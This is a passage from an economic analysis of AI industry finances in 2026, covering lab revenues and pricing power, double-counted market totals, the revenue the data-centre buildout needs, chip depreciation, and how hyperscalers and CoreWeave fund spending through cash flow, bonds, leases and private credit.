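Demirer and colleagues also studied how readily customers switch models, and their findings are fairly favourable to the closed labs. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45 per cent in August 2025 to 25 per cent in December. Closed labs usually kept a model's price constant and launched its successor at about the same price. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each new Sonnet drew its users mainly from the previous one.

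Over a few months, customers are much less loyal. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google had more than 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. None of the ten models that customers used most in December had existed in February. On Microsoft's Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their usage to one. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because Azure sold little besides OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that left for Claude would have disappeared from the data.

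Willingness to pay also varies widely by type of work. On OpenRouter, customers doing search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, against $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low price for legal work is discouraging for a lab that hopes to earn much from Harrow's law firms.

### What the labs earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on its November securities filing. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47 per cent, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes and has little to do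 with what customers pay.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million is about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. In 2025, Peterson notes, it lost over $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue, or more than $1.70 per dollar. The $567 million loss includes Anthropic's large research costs, so customers must be paying far more than it costs to serve them, something few commodity sellers manage. According to the digest on SnipVote, Anthropic told investors that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Revenue still grew by more than $5 billion in the third quarter alone.

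OpenAI publishes less, but it reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report of a private presentation in which the company projected a total free-cash-flow deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Such a deficit reflects how much a company plans to build as well as how much it earns. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said revenue from business customers grew 32 per cent from June to July. Roytburg thinks the growth came from a larger share of the market.

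Friar also wants to charge business customers for completed work instead of by the token. If OpenAI could do that, it would have a better chance of capturing value, because customers would compare the price of a finished bundle of deeds with a clerk's $200 rather than with the cost of running a model. Competition would still limit how much OpenAI could charge, as it did for Harrow.

Cloud companies that resell the labs' models keep some of the revenue. In 2025, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, and Peterson puts the fees at about 16 per cent of those sales, or $351 million. Anthropic reports the full amount the customer pays as revenue and treats the fee as an expense, while another company might report only what it receives. On a $100 sale with a $16 fee, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $84, with the same profit. Labs appear to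 differ in which method they use, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not exactly comparable.

### Counting the same dollar twice

The same problem is much worse for the industry as a whole, because money passed from one company to the next counts as revenue for each of them. If Harrow's lab passes $6 of its $10 on to a cloud provider, the three companies' sales add up to $66 for each $50 bundle, and sellers appear to have captured 33 per cent of the clerk's $200 instead of 25. An accurate total has to count sales at only one point in the chain, preferably to the final customer, or subtract the overlaps.

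*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), an analysis of 68 AI sellers on a personal website, estimates their revenue after removing sales counted more than once. Microsoft's AI sales were running at $37 billion a year, and the analysis deducts $11 billion of that as overlap with OpenAI. CoreWeave got 67 per cent of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the capacity to its own customers. The server makers Dell, SuperMicro, HPE and Arista had about $77 billion of AI sales between them, but most of that was the cost of chips already counted in the sales of Nvidia and others, and less than $11 billion was new. The analysis also deducts $7 billion for overlap between Anthropic and its cloud partners, but that figure is an assumption because the companies don't disclose one.

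After the deductions, $63 billion to $73 billion a year in revenue remained in May 2026. This figure is too low, probably by a lot. It includes only revenue that appears in securities filings or that executives stated in dollars, so it leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's own sales, then estimated at $25 billion and $19 billion a year. It also subtracts the two labs' overlap with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so some of their revenue isn't counted at all. Anthropic's filing has since made the figure out of date.

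Published totals for the AI market in 2025 range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The lower figure, from the venture firm Menlo Ventures, covers what American companies deliberately spent on generative AI. The higher figure, from Gartner, includes the full price of any device with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to the total.

Surveying buyers avoids most of the double counting. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. The 2026 figure comes to about $280 billion across the private sector, but it reflects plans, and some of the money may go to firms' own staff or to consultants rather than to companies that sell AI. The typical firm on Ramp spends less than a tenth as much per employee, which fits with a few heavy spenders accounting for most of the total.

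### Where sellers can hold a price

AI sellers capture the smallest share of value from individuals. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, and even sceptics about the surplus estimates agree that those users get some benefit. Companies that host open-weight models also capture little, since any competitor can offer the same model for less. OpenAI can still win customers for its cheaper closed models, but it has had to cut prices steeply to do so.

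Anthropic is the main evidence on the other side. Its customers on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens in September, according to Roytburg, while OpenAI's paid 48 cents. Anthropic had charged nearly double for most of the year. Kharazian told her that the company "probably has some pricing power" but that "that edge is wearing down". PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains the premium by the cost of a completed task, which is the price of one attempt times the number of attempts needed. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $1.11 per completed task, while one that costs 60 cents and succeeds half the time costs $1.20, not counting the time people spend finding failures. A customer may therefore save money on difficult work by paying more per token.

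The premium lasts only while a model is ahead. Roytburg describes how Anthropic's average price jumped when it released Fable 5, and OpenAI's when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, before both drifted down again. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level in two years. In Nordhaus's terms, a lab may at first capture far more than 7 per cent of a new model's value, but that advantage disappears much faster than 20 per cent a year, and the lab keeps its income only by releasing a better model. Training the next model is therefore a recurring cost, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet shown that it can cover that cost from sales year after year and still make a profit.

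## How much revenue the buildout needs

A data centre has to earn back its cost, plus a return for its investors, before its equipment stops being worth running. The amount it must earn each year depends on its cost, how long its parts last and the return investors expect, not on how useful AI is to buyers.

Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend $1 trillion between them on capital expenditure in 2027. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. On the same split, the four companies would spend $650 billion on servers and networking equipment and $350 billion on data centres. The calculation here assumes that the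 data centres last 20 years and that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year.

The sum then works like a mortgage. A fixed yearly payment that repays a cost over *n* years, with interest at rate *r*, is

yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−n))

The servers must earn $149 billion a year and the buildings $41 billion, or $190 billion together. If the servers are worth running for only three years, they must earn $261 billion a year, and the total rises to about $302 billion.

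Those amounts have to be left over after running costs. The Information reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. On that figure, $1 trillion buys at least 20 gigawatts. Running 20 gigawatts all year takes about 175 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $14 billion at 8 cents each. Staff, repairs, insurance and local taxes add to that. A rough guess for the total is $40 billion a year, and even an error of half in that guess would affect the revenue needed less than how long the servers last.

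Application companies and labs keep some of what final customers pay. In *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Hong (2026) reports that Gartner expects no more than 30 per cent of AI revenue to count towards the infrastructure. The table assumes a more generous 50 per cent. The last two rows divide customers' payments by the share of value that sellers capture, first using Harrow's figure of 25 per cent and then the 8 per cent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures imply for chatbots.

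| For $1 trillion of spending, each year | Six-year servers | Three-year servers |
|---|---|---|
| Assets must earn, after running costs | $190 billion | $302 billion |
| Owners' revenue, with $40 billion of running costs | $230 billion | $342 billion |
| Customers' payments, if half reaches the owners | $460 billion | $685 billion |
| Value to customers, if sellers capture 25 per cent | $1.8 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
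| Value to customers, if sellers capture 8 per cent | $5.8 trillion | $8.6 trillion |

If AI sellers capture a quarter of the value their products create for users, one year of spending on this scale pays off only if that value is roughly 6 per cent of US GDP. If they capture 8 per cent, the value must be about three times as large. Each further trillion dollars spent while the earlier equipment is still in use raises the required value by the same amount.

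### How long an AI chip earns money

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the largest technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed in November 2026, arguing that software can keep old hardware productive.

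As with Harrow's scanners, the assumed life of the servers affects reported profit but not cash. On $650 billion of servers, annual depreciation is $108 billion over six years and $217 billion over three. The schedules reflect what managers expect, and they have changed. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle all lengthened the lives of their servers in recent years, typically from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years back to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, and took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. Around the same time, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

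Burry's supporters see those opposite moves as proof that managers choose whatever number suits them. Cooper isn't persuaded, because accounting rules base a machine's life on how long the particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different replacement plans can both be right. He adds that a company that assumes too long a life must record larger charges later. Suppose a $60,000 server on a six-year schedule turns out after two years to have only two years left. The company has charged $20,000 so far, so it must charge the remaining $40,000 at $20,000 a year, twice the old rate, and explain this to its shareholders. Cooper does think that early depreciation may be too low, but he attributes this to American rules, which, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over that part's own life.

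Chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google and Microsoft retired three generations of Nvidia chips from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, while the chips still worked. A widely quoted failure rate of 9 per cent a year comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3, but Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to the job, most of which end with a restart. On Delta, an academic supercomputer, operators replaced six cards in total out of more than a thousand, an annual rate below 1 per cent for both types of chip on the machine.

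The main threat is obsolescence, because once a newer chip does the same work for less, the older one can attract customers only at a lower rent. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about building cheap AI servers from discarded parts, found that by March 2026 Nvidia's V100, launched in 2018, sold second-hand for $60, having lost 99.4 per cent of its launch price. The A100, launched in 2020, sold for $1,900, a loss of 84.2 per cent. These losses are less damaging to the hyperscalers than they look. A company that bought an A100 at launch and depreciated it over six years would by then have valued it in its accounts at about 3 per cent of its cost, while a buyer would have paid 16 per cent.

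Tunguz found chip rents rising in late 2026, which for now also supports the longer useful lives. Rajgopal accepts that old chips which still rent at good prices are useful, but warns that the market is thin and that shortages distort it. Rents in a shortage are weak evidence about rents in 2030, when far more capacity will be running. He also points out that a company can depreciate its chips correctly and still have made a bad investment, though both camps tend to treat the two questions as one.

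*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of using a model of a given quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, mainly because rivals release better models. At that rate, a chip that kept producing the same answers would earn 30 per cent of its original revenue after one year and 9 per cent after two. Chip rents have held up despite this because the same chip can run newer models with faster software, and so produce more or better work. Nadella's claim is plausible, but it depends on continued progress in models and software, which somebody has to pay for.

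Required revenue depends more on how a chip's earnings are spread over its life than on when it is retired. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, and no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule allows for that. If the $650 billion of servers run for six years but their net earnings fall by a quarter each year, they must earn about $253 billion in the first year and $60 billion in the last to return 10 per cent. Including the buildings, the first-year requirement is $294 billion, nearly as much as if the servers lasted only three years.

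### One year's spending against one year's revenue

People most often argue that AI is unprofitable by comparing a year's capital expenditure with that year's AI revenue. This comparison is misleading, and whether it overstates or understates the revenue needed depends on whether spending is growing. Suppose a company doubles its spending every year and then stops, and that each dollar must bring in 30 cents of revenue a year for five years, starting the year after it is spent.

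| Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue needed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | 0 |
| 2 | $100 billion | $15 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $45 billion |
| 4 | $400 billion | $105 billion |
| 5 | 0 | $225 billion |

If the company takes in $105 billion in year 4, it is exactly on schedule, even though its revenue is $295 billion less than its capital expenditure. A year later it has $225 billion of revenue and no capital expenditure, but it is still only on schedule. If it instead kept spending $400 billion every year, it would eventually need $600 billion of revenue a year, so matching its capital expenditure would not be enough. The year-4 gap still matters for cash, because somebody has to lend or invest the difference until the revenue arrives.

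David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024). He started with Nvidia's expected sales for the year and doubled them, because chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre. He doubled the result so that companies renting the chips could keep half of their revenue. He deducted a generous guess at what technology companies were earning from AI and reported a shortfall of $500 billion.

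Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue needed over several years to justify one year's chip purchases, though readers often take it as the revenue needed every year. The original 2023 version of his calculation explicitly used "lifetime revenue", as a quotation in Antoine Buteau's *lessons from david cahn* shows. His $500 billion hole therefore compares one year's income with several years' requirement. That comparison would be right if purchases stayed level for as long as the chips lasted, because the revenue needed each year would then equal the lifetime revenue needed for one year's purchases. Purchases were growing fast, so it overstated the shortfall at the time.

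Some of Cahn's other points have held up better. He argued that the owner of the only railway between two cities can set its price, whereas computing power is a commodity that anyone with chips can rent out by the hour. He also pointed to a forthcoming Nvidia chip with 2.5 times the performance for 25 per cent more money, which halves the cost of the same work and lowers the value of everything already installed. He was wrong about the timing, or at least early. He wrote that the chip shortage had eased, but more than two years later rents were rising. OpenAI's annual revenue, which he gave as $3.4 billion, has since grown several-fold. The purchases have grown too, and by July 2026 TechCrunch was writing about a "$3 trillion question", according to StrictlyVC's *openai loses top exec fidji simo*.

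### Rival estimates for the industry

The asset manager PIMCO calculated in 2025 that $200 billion of servers could handle 4.9 billion ordinary chatbot users, with a range of 2 billion to 8 billion. At $20 a month each, they would pay about $1.2 trillion a year. This is what full data centres could bring in at that price, and it is far more than they need, though PIMCO presents it as a sign of how much optimism the spending requires. On the method used above, $200 billion of six-year servers and a matching amount of buildings must earn about $59 billion a year, or $12 per user per year. With that many users, almost any price would be enough. The risk is that fewer people use the servers, or that heavier uses such as coding agents fill them and bring in too little revenue per hour.

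The most widely reported figure comes from Gartner (2026), which estimated in October that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return. It forecast no more than $3.6 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion. Gartner analyst Will Sommer says in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) that nearly $1 trillion of the spending falls in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030. In April, Sommer had said that AI companies would need close to $2 trillion a year by 2029, according to Futurism.

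The $8.5 trillion figure seems to assume that equipment bought in 2029 and 2030 must pay for itself by the end of 2030, which no investor in six-year servers would expect. Suppose instead that spending rises smoothly along Gartner's path, each year's purchases start earning the year after, and owners need a 12 per cent return. If servers last six years and earn evenly, and running costs stay in the same proportion as before, the revenue needed by the end of 2030 is about $3.5 trillion, slightly less than Gartner expects owners to receive. If servers last three years, it is about $4.6 trillion, $1 trillion more than Gartner expects. So on Gartner's revenue forecast, the buildout roughly pays for itself with six-year servers but loses heavily with three-year ones.

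This is less comforting than it sounds because Gartner's forecast already seems to assume that AI sales will more than quadruple in four years. Hong reports that Gartner expects $4.4 trillion of AI revenue by 2030. That looks like the figure for 2030 alone, because steady growth from the $1 trillion that Gartner forecasts for 2026 to that level would give about $12 trillion over the period, and 30 per cent of that is $3.6 trillion. Gartner also expects the 12 per cent return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so it allows for a late payoff as well as large write-downs.

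Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings have argued since 2025 that AI is a financial bubble. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), they count $1.2 trillion of AI investment since 2024 by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, against $277 billion of AI revenue. That gap of about $1 trillion is a poor measure of whether the investment will pay off, because most of the equipment is new and has had little time to earn revenue. For their main estimate, they instead calculate how much future revenue would repay the investment, discounting each year's revenue at the companies' cost of capital. By this estimate, the six companies need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to break even and $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses.

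The mortgage-style calculation gives about $1.7 trillion over six years for the same $1.2 trillion. Bernstein and Cummings require more revenue than that, probably because they allow for higher operating costs or a quicker recovery of the buildings' cost. By their estimate, the six companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion of AI revenue in the next year, three to four and a half times what they made in the past year. If the companies go on to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, as analysts expect, they would need $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is roughly their total revenue from all businesses over the past ten years.

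Bernstein and Cummings' more fundamental argument is that customers may adopt AI too slowly. In 1900 electricity drove 5 per cent of American machinery, and it took another thirty years to reach 80 per cent because factories had to reorganise around it. Railways and power lines lasted long enough for demand to catch up, but chips bought in 2026 won't still be useful in 2040. The danger is obvious, but the evidence so far points the other way, because chips are in short supply and customers are already using the ones that exist. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. Bernstein and Cummings' figures require slower growth than that, but from a far larger base.

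Bain is more pessimistic still, estimating that the buildout will need $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031, with capital expenditure approaching $1.5 trillion a year (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*). That ratio of four dollars in annual sales to each dollar of annual investment is reasonable only if most of what customers pay stays with application companies and labs instead of reaching data centres.

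### What the labs' valuations require

Shareholders in the labs also need a return, and Peterson calculated how much revenue would give them one. He asked what each company would have to earn in its tenth year to justify the valuation at which investors bought shares in spring 2026, which was $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic.

Peterson's formula sets a company's value today equal to the sum of all its future free cash flow, with each year's cash discounted for the delay. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year for ten years, starting from an annual rate of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. Free cash flow is a fraction of revenue that starts at minus 10 per cent, since both companies spend more than they take in, and rises in equal steps to its mature level. After year ten, cash flow grows by 2 per cent a year for ever, and the formula adds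 the present value of that later cash flow as a single amount. Peterson then solves for the year-ten revenue that makes the total equal the company's value today.

If investors want 15 per cent a year and the mature margin is 25 per cent, OpenAI needs annual revenue of $1.32 trillion and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49 per cent a year for a decade, and Anthropic's by 41 per cent. If investors accept 10 per cent and the margin reaches 40 per cent, the two need $733 billion together, with growth of 31 per cent a year for OpenAI and 23 per cent for Anthropic. The combined totals are 56 and 15 per cent of a $5 trillion pool, one of the sizes that Peterson assumes for 2036.

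| Change to the harder case | Combined year-ten revenue |
|---|---|
| None | $2.79 trillion |
| 10 per cent return instead of 15 | $1.21 trillion |
| 40 per cent margin instead of 25 | $1.68 trillion |
| Both changes | $0.73 trillion |
| Cash flow after year ten worth half as much | $4.56 trillion |
| Valuations of $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | $5.37 trillion |

The return that investors demand matters most among the financial assumptions, because about three-quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. If a business produces $1 of free cash in year ten, and that amount grows by 2 per cent a year afterwards, the cash arriving after year ten is worth $1.94 today if investors want a 15 per cent return and $4.92 if they want 10 per cent. Doubling both companies' starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2 or 3 per cent, so a strong quarter is weak evidence that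 the valuation is right. The valuation depends much more on whether the labs can still hold their prices and margins in the late 2030s, which nobody has data on.

The last row uses valuations under discussion by the autumn, and its requirement exceeds the whole $5 trillion pool. Peterson does not conclude that the shares are overpriced. Investors may expect income from sources other than selling access to models, and he treats the valuations as targets without claiming they are correct.

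The labs could sustain high valuations and reward their shareholders while the owners of the data centres lost money, unless other customers rented most of the capacity. In Peterson's easier case, the labs keep 40 per cent of $733 billion as free cash and spend the other $440 billion. Even if all of that spending went on computing power, it would support only about $1.9 trillion of data centres with six-year servers, while Gartner expects the industry to spend $7.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the harder case, the labs have up to $2.1 trillion a year to spend, enough to support about $9 trillion of data centres, but only if they capture more than half of that $5 trillion pool.

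## How the buildout is financed and how the money could stop

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres mostly with cash from search advertising, software and online shopping. In 2026 most of them began to spend more than these businesses brought in, so the buildout now depends partly on bond buyers, banks, investment funds and others who can refuse to finance it.

The table lists the sources of money, starting with the steadiest and ending with the most fragile.

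| Source of money | Who loses first if AI earns too little | What would cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | The hyperscaler's shareholders | Weaker sales of older products, such as search advertising |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | Shareholders; bondholders lose their money only if the whole company fails | Much higher interest rates |
| New shares | Everyone who holds the shares | A falling share price |
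| Leases and project companies | The project's owners, unless a hyperscaler has guaranteed its value | Hyperscalers signing fewer leases |
| Private credit | Investors in the lending funds | Investors asking for their money back |
| Neoclouds' debt | The neocloud's shareholders, then its unsecured bondholders, then lenders with a claim on the chips | A few bad weeks in the bond market |
| Suppliers' investments in their customers | The supplier | A fall in the supplier's own sales |

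### When spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the steadiest source of funding because no outsider can withdraw it. Epoch AI compared the combined operating cash flow and capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using quarterly figures from their securities filings. It fitted a constant growth rate to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that cash flow grew by about 23 per cent a year and capital spending by about 70 per cent. If both trends continue, combined spending will exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026, and the five companies together will need savings or outside money to keep increasing spending at that rate.

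The gap then widens quickly. Setting both amounts to 100 in the year they cross gives this:

| | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of crossing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One year later | 123 | 170 | 47 |
| Two years later | 151 | 289 | 138 |

In July, analysts expected the five companies to spend about $730 billion in 2026, according to the Reuters analysis *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026). If their cash flow that year is about the same amount, the trends imply that spending will exceed cash flow by roughly $340 billion in 2027. Forecasters mostly expect spending to grow more slowly than 70 per cent. Fitzgerald thinks four of the companies will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be about 37 per cent more than they plan to spend in 2026 and would leave a gap nearer $100 billion.

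Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moves the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter, partly because Amazon collects so much of its cash at the end of the year. The projection also ignores what the new data centres will earn, which could make cash flow grow faster. But it leaves out finance leases too, which are long contracts that commit a company to years of payments but take little cash at signing, so the companies have committed to more than the spending figures include. All five remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over its life.

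### The results for the third quarter of 2026

The companies' results for that quarter are a fair test of the projection. In the next table, the free cash flow and cloud growth figures come from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), and the spending plans come from Fitzgerald.

| | When Epoch AI's trends cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
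|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion | 39% | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion | 103% | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion | – | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion | 48% | About $170 billion |

The four together spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in. Oracle had already reached that point, so the projection for the group was about right, but Alphabet and Meta reached it at least two quarters earlier than their own trends implied. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter running, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026). Part of the latest shortfall was temporary, since Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI chips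 it now sells to other companies, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine.

Demand for the data centres was strong. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose by about $39 billion from the same quarter of 2025, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeded supply. But the four companies' quarterly capital spending rose by about $96 billion over the same period. The cloud figures are also weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because some of Google's growth came from selling chips and some of the industry's revenue comes from labs that the same companies finance. In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to measure.

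The four companies still raised their planned capital spending for 2026, from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October. Fitzgerald notes that the October range was slightly below July's only because outside suppliers delivered capacity to Microsoft late. Amazon, Alphabet and others have told investors to expect substantially more spending in 2027. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to grow by 60 per cent in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion. TrendForce had earlier forecast growth of 50 per cent.

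Arete, another research firm, projected in September that the four would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. That spending figure already looks too low, because the plans for 2026 and the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects for 2027 would nearly reach it before 2028 begins.

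The older businesses that pay for most of the buildout may be weakening. Google's search revenue grew 19 per cent in the first quarter and 17 per cent in the second, but only 12 per cent in the third, against the 15 per cent analysts had expected, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Yet searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. That fits the worry that AI answers draw clicks away from advertisements, though a weak quarter for advertisers could also explain it.

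### Hyperscalers' bonds and shares

Hyperscalers that need more than their own cash usually sell bonds. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of the bonds that financially strong companies will sell worldwide. If chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the industry will borrow more than the British government does.

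Buyers of these bonds take little risk on AI itself. Alphabet owes them interest whether or not anybody uses its data centres, and it can pay it from advertising revenue. Their main risk is that interest rates rise, which lowers the price of bonds they already hold. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the usual reference point for corporate borrowing, rose past 5.30 per cent in early October 2026, its highest since 2002, according to AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The Bank of England thinks demand for money to fund AI may be pushing rates up.

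Higher interest rates alone would probably slow the buildout only a little. By the mortgage formula used earlier, $1 trillion of data centres with six-year servers must earn $190 billion a year if investors want a 10 per cent return, and about $205 billion if they want 12 per cent. Chips lose their usefulness so quickly that most of the yearly cost is repayment of the original sum, so the interest rate matters much less than it would for a railway. A borrower is in much more danger if it cannot get a loan at any rate it can afford.

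Selling new shares avoids that danger because the company never has to repay the money it raises, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings lists share sales among the funding sources that hyperscalers increasingly use.

The largest companies would find it hard to exhaust share sales as a source of money. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent on 29 October, taking nearly $500 billion off its market value (Miller 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*). These figures imply that it was worth about $4 trillion before the fall and $3.5 trillion after. Raising $50 billion would have meant selling about 1.3 per cent of the company the day before the fall and 1.4 per cent the day after.

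Oracle is in a weaker position. Its capital spending was $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, or 174 per cent of its operating cash flow, up from 47 per cent four years earlier, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion by selling bonds and shares, but its shares had lost 36 per cent of their value by July, so it had to sell many more of them to raise the same amount as in January.

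### Data centres that somebody else owns

A hyperscaler can also have another company own the data centre. Typically, investors set up a company, often called a special purpose vehicle, for a single project. It borrows most of the construction cost and leases the finished building to the hyperscaler, and the rent repays the loan. Meta has arranged two projects along these lines, in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will invest 20 per cent of that, about $8 billion, and start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

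If AI disappoints, contract terms will determine who bears the losses. Suppose a hyperscaler signs a short lease and its lenders worry that the building will be worth little when the lease ends. The hyperscaler can promise them a minimum value of, say, $20 billion. If the building then sells for $14 billion, the hyperscaler pays the $6 billion difference. Lenders call this a residual value guarantee. It leaves the hyperscaler with the loss, even though its accounts may have shown little sign of it. S&P says that such arrangements make hyperscalers' credit harder to analyse. Fitzgerald, who has followed these companies' spending for years, did not know whether Meta's 20 per cent would appear in its reported capital expenditure.

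Some of the lenders behind such projects are private credit funds, which collect money from investors such as insurers and pension funds and lend it directly to companies. These loans rarely trade, so investors have no market price that would show when a borrower is in trouble. This is one reason lenders watch CoreWeave, whose bonds do trade. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) described the fall of those bonds in October as one of the clearest tests so far of how private lenders price AI. The ECB thinks euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could still lose money through their ties to funds and other lenders that are directly exposed.

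### What CoreWeave pays to borrow

CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $21.6 billion six months earlier. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), the debt included about $13.6 billion in delayed-draw loans, $5.1 billion in equipment finance, and $16.6 billion in bonds, some of which investors can exchange for shares. A lender promises a delayed-draw loan in advance, and the borrower takes it in instalments as it buys equipment.

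The company expected to spend $35 billion to $39 billion on capital investment in 2026, against revenue of at most $13.2 billion. Even with no running costs, it would need more than $20 billion of outside money that year. Interest equalled 24 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and its interest bill for the first half of 2026 nearly matched that for all of 2025.

In June CoreWeave sold bonds that pay 9.625 per cent a year and mature in 2032. By mid-October buyers wanted a yield of nearly 15 per cent, and the company's shares fell about 16 per cent in a day. Because the bonds' payments are fixed, the higher yield meant a bond bought for $100 in June was worth about $80. Bondholders took that loss, and CoreWeave's payments on those bonds did not change. But the company had to keep borrowing. If it had raised the $20 billion or more it still needed at October's yield instead of June's, it would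 have paid over $1 billion a year more in interest.

High borrowing costs were mainly a problem for CoreWeave and companies like it. When CoreWeave's bond yield reached 15 per cent, the average yield on bonds from borrowers with weak credit was 8.41 per cent, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). By 6 November CoreWeave's yield had passed 16 per cent, and insuring its debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026), which cites CNBC.

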